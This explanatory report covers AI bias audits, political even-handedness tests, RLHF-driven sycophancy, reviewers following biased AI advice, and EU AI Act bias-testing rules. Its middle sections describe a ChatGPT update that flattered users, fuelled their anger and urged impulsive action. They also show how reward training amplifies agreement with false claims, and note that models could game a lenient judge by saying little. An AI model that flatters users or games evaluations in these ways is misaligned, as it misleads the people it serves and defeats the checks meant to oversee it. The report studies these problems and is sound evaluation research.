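Replacing a model can change the form of a bias as well as its size. DeepSeek-V3.1's funding rate was 7 percentage points higher for founders from elite universities than for others, and the elite founders it funded received about €30,000 more than the other funded founders. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4, reduced the difference in amount to about €9,000 but raised the gap in funding rates to 33 points. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

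Some findings did last, as models gave more to founders from elite universities and to women in all 16 runs. An old audit may therefore still indicate the direction of a bias, even when its size is out of date. Facchini also found that providers give between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model. An annual audit could therefore be out of date within a week. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and recording the version behind every response.

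### Political prompts and judge models

Political prompts have no answer key, and a model's responses can't simply be checked for equality, since an essay for a tax cut should differ from one against it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which a model gets the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as for help with Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes.

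A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each pair of replies on three criteria. The main one was even-handedness, meaning that both replies were helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The other two criteria were whether the replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused to help.

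Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies, more than any other model. Llama 4 Maverick refused most often, at 9%.

The Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic had recently added instructions on political balance to Claude's prompt and says that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. The five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may therefore be partly due to those instructions.

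Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness, though it ranked two competitors above itself. To check the grading, Anthropic had other models judge a sample of the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on whether a pair of replies was even-handed 94% of the time, and with GPT-5 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs passed. The six scores average about 90%. If two judges each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 92% gives a Cohen's kappa of (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, which is only moderate agreement.

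The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue was complex. It also passed some pairs that Claude graded as failures because one side got a noticeably better argument. Under GPT-5's looser standard, a model could improve its score by saying little, much as a model can on BBQ by answering "unknown".

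Claude's reading is closer to Anthropic's written definition, which asks for similar depth and evidence on both sides. But a judge's agreement with the definition, or with another judge, does not show that the definition is right. The radiologists' close agreement on chest X-ray reports had the same limitation. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support, so a better check would be to ask supporters of each side to rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

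Equal treatment may also be the wrong goal when the evidence favours one side, because a model that makes both cases look equally strong would score well but mislead the reader. Anthropic lists factual accuracy as a separate aim, but the test's three measures do not check it. The test also covers only single replies to short prompts, so it cannot detect a slant that develops over a long conversation. Anthropic notes that a very different measure of political bias could give quite different results.

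### Do the tests agree, and do they predict behaviour in use?

The tests often give different results, even for the same model. According to *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, the audit of Jev that included BBQ questions found no demographic effect, but another audit that swapped pronouns in questions about occupations found that some answers changed with gender. Keita and colleagues cite a study of three tasks in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers and largest in advice on negotiating a salary. A good BBQ score is therefore weak evidence that a model will treat job applicants equally, and neither kind of test covers political slant.

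None of these studies compared its test results with a model's decisions about real applicants, so it is still unknown how well the tests predict behaviour in use. A matched-pair test probably predicts it best if the employer runs the test in its own system, with its actual prompt, job description and output format. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a few details could create a gap, and Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests.

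An employer could take a sample of past applications, change the names and other demographic signals, shuffle the order and run each version through the model several times. It could plant a known gap to confirm that the test would detect one, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. The test would miss gaps that come from the contents of applications, so the employer would also have to compare selection rates among actual applicants for each job.

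## User ratings and human reviewers

Human ratings influence how a model is trained, so the model can learn a preference that raters consistently share. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had become too flattering, although users who tried it before release had liked it. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user who needs correcting. People who check a model's answers can also make mistakes because their own judgement tends to move towards the model's.

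### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The update also included changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

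Offline tests, which use stored prompts, generally gave good results, as did a trial of the new model with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI decided to release the model based on the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

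| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update |
| 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | Published its detailed account |

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

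OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' votes probably made the shift larger. This is plausible, but OpenAI's accounts include no results from removing the changes one at a time, so how much the votes contributed is unknown. The user trial was also a poor check on the votes' effect because it relied partly on thumbs votes, which the update had trained the model to win.

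OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and base training more on users' long-term satisfaction.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

A thumbs vote rates a single answer, and OpenAI's accounts do not give the formula that turned votes into a reward. The standard method uses comparisons between two answers, and its mathematics is public. Suppose a user says something false, and raters choose between an answer that agrees and one that corrects the mistake. Developers train a reward model to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

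P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training looks for the scores that give the lowest average loss over all comparisons:

Loss = −ln P(preferred answer over the other one)

If raters choose the answer that agrees with the user in 55 of 100 comparisons, the reward model's average loss is 0.693 when it scores both answers the same, 0.688 when it scores the agreeing answer 0.2 higher, and 0.763 when it scores that answer 1 higher. The loss is lowest when the gap is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. At this stage, the reward model's scores accurately reflect the raters' slight preference.

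The exaggeration comes when the developer trains the language model to earn high rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual objective, which raises the reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another, the ideal result is:

New odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

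Here β is the strength of the training. With a gap of 0.2, the model agrees with the false claim this often:

| Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 45% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 7% |

A 55% preference among raters can therefore produce a model that agrees 88% of the time. Collecting more ratings from the same people would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the 0.2 gap more precise. The effect is much weaker when the model was already nearly certain to correct the user (bottom row).

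Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions to which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with the models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy on many questions while increasing it on a large minority.

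The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would exactly cancel the effect. But a developer would need software that reliably detects such agreement during training, and the paper supports this particular correction with a proof but no experiment.

### Do raters prefer flattery?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of what raters prefer, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' preferences that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of that choice. Still, no single feature changed an answer's chance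 of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

That analysis did not separate flattery from agreement with users who were right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two for three datasets with different raters. A judge model rated how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 test items, it matched the majority of three human labellers, all co-authors of the study, 92% of the time. In the table, "gap" is how often the preferred answer was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable.

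| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Crowdworkers playing the part of a user | Users of a public site that compares models | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
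| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The formula above widens this small gap. With β = 5 and a model that starts at 50%, agreement would rise to 86% using the Chatbot Arena figure and to 62% using the Community Alignment figure.

The choice of raters matters most when the user is wrong about a moral or personal question. Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured the answer that took the user's side, while the annotators in five countries slightly favoured the other one. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so the table does not show that nationality or background caused the difference. To test that, researchers would have to give both groups the same answers and instructions. Recruiting in five countries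 also does not make a group representative of ChatGPT's users. Thumbs votes have a similar problem, because they come only from users who choose to click.

Replacing the raters with a judge model does not necessarily solve this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges whose grading instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions de-emphasised those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

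### Flattery in newer models

Many tests from 2023 are now too easy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy* found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged it. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran similar tests on newer models, 22 of 24 sycophancy rates were zero. But these models still tended to put users' feelings ahead of frankness. On one set of personal questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for human respondents, though the sample had only ten prompts.

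In a much larger comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) told 102 models from 17 companies which way a user was leaning on each of 30 decisions. Every model, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend since 2024. Sycophancy can still vary considerably within one model family. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score was 2.77 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 3.66 for 2.5 Flash and 2.64 for 3.0 Flash.

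How people use a model also affects how sycophantic it is. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a difference between chat apps and the programming interfaces to the same models. A developer who tests only through the programming interface may therefore misjudge what ordinary users see.

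Studies disagree about whether users want more flattery. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that Cheng and colleagues found sycophantic answers increased users' trust and made them prefer the model. But in an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann found that making a chatbot more sycophantic made users rate it as less useful and less enjoyable. Their ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments on the user's side, compared with 77% for the altered one. Both results could be right if people like some validation but find too much of it tiresome.

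The same experiment suggests that the harm is smaller than many people fear. Participants said which way they were leaning before they used the chatbot. The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it still gave them useful information. The more sycophantic version removed nearly all of this benefit, but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. The tasks were mostly standard ones from economics, so the result may not apply to someone asking about a quarrel or a delusion.

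### Reviewers who follow the model

Employers often respond to worries about biased AI by keeping a person in charge of the decision. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Hashky and Ragan (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, say that people can greatly reduce bias by overriding automated decisions. Human review does this only if reviewers disagree with the system when it is wrong.

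Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States and 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five men for an interview. Two candidates were White, two were of another race (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Picking three therefore meant favouring one group. The first round had no AI advice, and the other three had simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of bias. After exclusions, the researchers had 1,526 rounds to analyse. These are the results for high-status jobs:

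| AI recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Always for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always against them | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. The researchers had based the 74% figure on how often three real language models preferred White candidates. Participants resisted only the most extreme bias, and only slightly. Even those who called the recommendations poor often followed them.

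The experiment probably overstates how closely a recruiter would follow bad advice. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting the AI's choice, and the AI never recommended the unqualified man. Participants were also recruited online for a small fixed payment and had little at stake. But reviewers in real hiring also face many similar applicants and little time, and bias is hardest to notice in those decisions.

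Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This is a timed sorting task, common in bias training, that measures how readily people link a race with high or low status. Taking the test beforehand appeared to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence for such training.

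### Bias passed from people to AI and back

People can also adopt a model's bias in their own judgements. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and said whether each set was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their 5,000 answers classified sets as sad 65% of the time.

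Another 50 people then worked with this model. They judged each set of faces, saw the model's answer, and could then change their own. Before working with the model, they had answered "sad" 50% of the time. While working with it, their first answers, given before they saw the model's, were "sad" 56% of the time on average and 61% by the last block of trials. A similar group that saw other people's answers showed no such shift.

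The model exaggerated the bias because the labels were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it also leaned 3 points towards "sad". When they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it labelled every face "sad". If the labels are unrelated to the faces and 53% of them are "sad", always answering "sad" gives the highest accuracy. Labels that are both inconsistent and slightly biased can therefore produce a much more biased model than either fault would alone.

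Glickman and Sharot stopped after one round and did not train a second model on the drifted answers, so their experiment does not show that the bias would keep growing, as it can when police patrols generate their own crime records. They also did not measure how long the drift lasts.

They found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Of the pictures it made of financial managers, 85% showed White men. People who briefly saw such pictures became more likely to choose a White man when asked which of six faces was probably the financial manager, with the share rising from 32% to 38%. The share did not rise in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns.

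Working with an accurate algorithm had the opposite effect. When people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving right, it cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, again in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them, so asking reviewers whether an AI has swayed them is a poor check.

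### When human feedback improves an evaluation

A common safeguard is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. This stops them from copying that answer and leaves a record of what they thought. But people in the face experiment did this, and their judgements still drifted towards the model's over 300 trials. In their first block with the model, only 51% of their answers were "sad", so reviewers new to a model may be nearly independent of it. An organisation could use new reviewers for its evaluations, or regularly give existing ones cases with known answers and no AI advice.

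An organization can also hide the AI's advice in a random sample of cases and compare decisions made with and without it. Without the first round of the hiring experiment, nobody could have told that the 75% preference for White candidates came from the AI. With about 50 decisions of each kind, a difference between 49% and 75% would be statistically significant. Detecting a five-point difference just as reliably would take nearly 1,600 of each. Developers can also audit user ratings by drawing a random sample and checking whether the answers that users liked were correct. This kind of check revealed the 23-point preference for agreement on invalid moral claims, which the 8.6-point average for Chatbot Arena had partly hidden.

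Expert raters help most when a wrong answer sounds convincing. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers without internet access to choose between answers that corrected a misconception and persuasive ones that confirmed it. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were not the users who held the false belief, so independent raters did not fully solve the problem. The ChatGPT episode is also evidence for using experts, since OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that did not show up in the user trial.

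Experts are less reliable at predicting how people will behave. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of sycophantic advice in their experiment, and 82% wrongly expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Experts are better used to check answers against facts or a written standard than to guess how the answers will affect people.

Appeals can correct individual labels, because a rejected applicant may know something the reviewer did not. None of the studies above measured how much appeals improve a dataset, and the improvement will probably differ between groups. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 40 people in each of two groups. If 20 people in the first group appeal successfully and only 4 in the second, 20 wrong labels remain in the first group and 36 in the second. The appeals have made the labels more accurate overall, but they have also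 introduced a difference in errors between the groups.

People also rarely appeal against a mistake that pleases them. An applicant whom the system wrongly accepted has no reason to complain, and a ChatGPT user who enjoys a flattering answer is unlikely to click thumbs-down. To find those errors, the organisation has to check a random sample of the decisions and answers that nobody complained about.

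## European rules for testing bias

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish impact ratios but sets no limit on them. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require companies to examine "high-risk" systems for bias before selling them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit, education and welfare. These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the technical standard on how to test for bias is still a draft.

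The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, rather than on the deployer, which uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives both definitions. If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

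### What Articles 10 and 15 ask for

*Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) summarises Article 10's rules on data. Providers must manage their training, validation and test data in ways that suit the system's purpose. They must look for possible sources of bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Their statistical properties must also suit the groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system.

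Several of these duties address problems that do not show up in an accuracy figure. Providers have to consider how they labelled the data and what they assume the data measure. Under this rule, the developer of the American health score would have had to state that it was using spending to measure need, and an inspector could then have challenged that assumption. Providers must also pay particular attention to feedback loops, like the one between patrols and crime records.

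Article 15 requires a level of accuracy that is appropriate for the system's purpose and consistent over its lifetime, but the Act sets no minimum. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The technical documentation, which authorities can inspect, must give accuracy for particular groups as well as overall.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

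A provider needs to know people's ethnic origin to compare error rates between ethnic groups. EU data protection law generally forbids processing this and other "special categories" of data, such as religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a provider can more easily test for differences in error rates by sex or age.

Article 10 originally contained an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when they needed it to find and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. A bank that buys a credit score can therefore use sensitive data to test the score for bias on its own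 applicants, though Article 4a does not require it to.

The conditions are still strict. The organisation must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- replace names with codes or protect identities in a similar way, and control who has access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first
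- record why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection authorities urged in January that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text keeps that limit.

These safeguards protect people's privacy but can make a test harder to check. Read literally, the third condition would stop a bank from doing what pymetrics did and giving the records to outside researchers. Once the records are deleted, a later inspector could have the bank's results but not the data needed to repeat the test.

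### The new dates

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the standards were late. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028. Article 4a belongs to a chapter that already applies, so companies can start testing with sensitive data now.

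Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore keep using an old credit score for years without having to meet these duties, and would have a reason not to improve it.

### The draft standard on bias

The Act does not specify how to measure bias or how large a gap is acceptable. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in such details. Companies do not have to follow the resulting standards. But once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers.

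The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is a draft. It covers bias in data and bias from design choices in the algorithm, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes two companion standards, one on the quality of datasets, including whether they are representative and correct, and one on accuracy.

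The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. The most detailed public description comes from Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, an opinion article. By this account, a provider must:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. Choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice.
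3. Fix the error tolerances before testing.
4. Test the data and the system's outputs. Testing real-world outcomes is only recommended.
5. Record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

The draft also notes that no system can do best on every measure at once. It requires providers to show that their systems are acceptable.

DIN confirms the draft's scope and dates it November 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* confirms that the Commission requested it. Neither page describes the five steps, so this report relies on Napolitano's account for them.

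The requirements may also change. The ETUC newsletter reports that an earlier draft standard, on quality management, drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support in its public enquiry. The standards bodies revised it, and the EU cited the final version in October 2026. Comments on the bias draft may have less effect. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track in which a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote, leaving the comments for the next version. If prEN 18283 takes the fast track, its first edition could closely resemble the current draft.

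### Testing an invented credit score

Suppose a company has developed a score that banks use to decide whether to approve a loan. It tests the score on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 9,000 repaid and 1,000 defaulted. A bank following the score would refuse 450 of the borrowers who repaid and approve 350 of those who defaulted. The score is correct for the other 9,200, so its benchmark accuracy is 92%.

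For the bias profile, the company first selects sex, ethnic origin and age from the Charter's list. It leaves out property, which is also on the list, arguing that a lender has to consider what applicants own.

Next it chooses a measure for each group. For women and a large ethnic minority, the main risk is that banks refuse people who would have repaid, so the company measures what share of those who would repay are refused. For people under 25, it is more worried about loans they cannot afford, so it measures the share of approved borrowers who default.

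It then requires each group's rate on either measure to be less than three percentage points above everyone else's. Each group's share of the test set must also be at least four-fifths of its share of loan applicants.

To show that a gap is within the tolerance, the company has to allow for chance. One standard way is to calculate an upper limit for the gap, where r₁ and r₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people behind them:

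Upper limit = (r₁ − r₂) + 1.645 × √[r₁ × (1 − r₁) ÷ n₁ + r₂ × (1 − r₂) ÷ n₂]

The score passes only if this limit is below three points. If the true gap were exactly three points, the score would pass by luck about 5% of the time.

| Group and measure | Group's rate | Everyone else's rate | Gap | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women: repayers refused | 240 of 4,000 (6.0%) | 210 of 5,000 (4.2%) | 1.8 points | 2.6 points | Pass |
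| Ethnic minority: repayers refused | 26 of 400 (6.5%) | 424 of 8,600 (4.9%) | 1.6 points | 3.6 points | Fail |
| Under 25: approved borrowers who default | 72 of 800 (9.0%) | 278 of 8,100 (3.4%) | 5.6 points | 7.3 points | Fail |

With two failures out of three, the company cannot declare the score acceptable by its own rules, despite the 92% accuracy.

The gap is smaller for the ethnic minority than for women, but the score fails for the minority because 400 people are too few to rule out a gap of three points. The significance test that researchers applied to the pymetrics data would give the opposite results, with a clear gap for women (z = 3.9) and none for the minority (z = 1.4). A company benefits from having little data on a group under the significance test, but this test gives it a reason to collect more, because the score would pass with about 900 repayers from the minority and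 the same rates.

The data fail their test too, which points to the same problem. The minority makes up 9% of loan applicants but only 4.5% of the past borrowers in the test set. If this is because banks used to refuse many of its members, these are selective labels, and adding more past borrowers would not fill the gap.

The company could require a higher score for people under 25. This would reduce defaults, but banks would also refuse more young people who would have repaid. The bias profile would not show this because the company chose a different measure for that group.

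### What fixing the tolerances achieves

Committing in advance to a tolerance and a measure stops the company from choosing them to suit these results. Otherwise, it could set the tolerance at four points so that the result for the minority passes, or judge the under-25s by refusals instead of defaults.

A company could still choose a lenient tolerance at the start. With a limit of eight points, the score would pass all three output tests. Napolitano mentions no maximum, so preventing this depends largely on whether authorities question weak justifications. They may find this difficult, as Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law, lists ambiguous thresholds among the open challenges.

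This flexibility makes sense because the measures conflict, and the most important error in lending is not the same as in cancer screening. A single legal limit for all systems would suit some uses badly. Having each provider choose and explain its measures creates a record that an authority can compare with any harm that later occurs. For example, the record would show whether the provider had considered young borrowers.

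Making tests of real-world outcomes optional is harder to defend. Smart Check's bias changed direction between stored applications and the live pilot, and a test of stored data and outputs could not have revealed that change. The AI Act separately requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use, but the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for the monitoring plan. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

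### Who checks the provider

Most providers will assess their own systems. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can currently need an outside assessment. A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, but it must then document its reasons and register the system. Unlike New York City's law, the European rules include a pass mark, but the provider sets it and shares the results only with the authorities.

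Napolitano objects that people cannot contest choices they don't know about. Someone refused a loan has certain rights to an explanation, but no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose or what gap it accepted. Her main example is Facebook's job ads. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France, women made up 93% of the people shown ads for preschool teachers and 6% of those shown ads for mechanics. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France later ruled that this was discriminatory, but they did so only because an outside group had investigated.

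Under the Digital Omnibus, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a provider's documents through the authority that supervises AI products, which must respond without undue delay. These bodies still need a reason to ask. If providers published the groups, measures and tolerances they chose for bias testing, outsiders could notice a missing group or a lenient tolerance without learning much about how the model works.

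Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision, arguing that its system shows advertisements to the people most interested in them. The case raises a question about the draft's scope. According to the ETUC newsletter, the draft covers bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, so a company might claim that a gap was part of the design. This should not be a defence under the Act itself, because Article 10 also covers bias that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and such discrimination can be unintentional.

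### Standards bodies and value questions

Critics also doubt that standards bodies should handle these questions. A provider that meets the Act's requirements puts the CE mark on its system, as manufacturers do on toys and electrical goods. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the mark had never before certified respect for fundamental rights. Davis and Schmidt argue that the Act leaves difficult moral questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. Those bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer such questions alone, and the interested parties may never agree on the answers.

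Davis and Schmidt also see advantages in standards, because standards bodies can update technical rules faster than lawmakers can and a recognised standard gives companies legal certainty. But they warn that a standard on bias could be too vague to help or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. As Napolitano describes it, the draft avoids rigidity by letting the provider choose the measure. The standards bodies therefore do not have to decide what is fair, but two companies could pass under the same standard while using different definitions of fairness.

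Outsiders have also had little chance to follow the drafting, because projects are confidential while work continues. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency in this process. In a 2026 letter, Ombudsman Anjinho asked whether the Commission has legal means to make the standards bodies more open.
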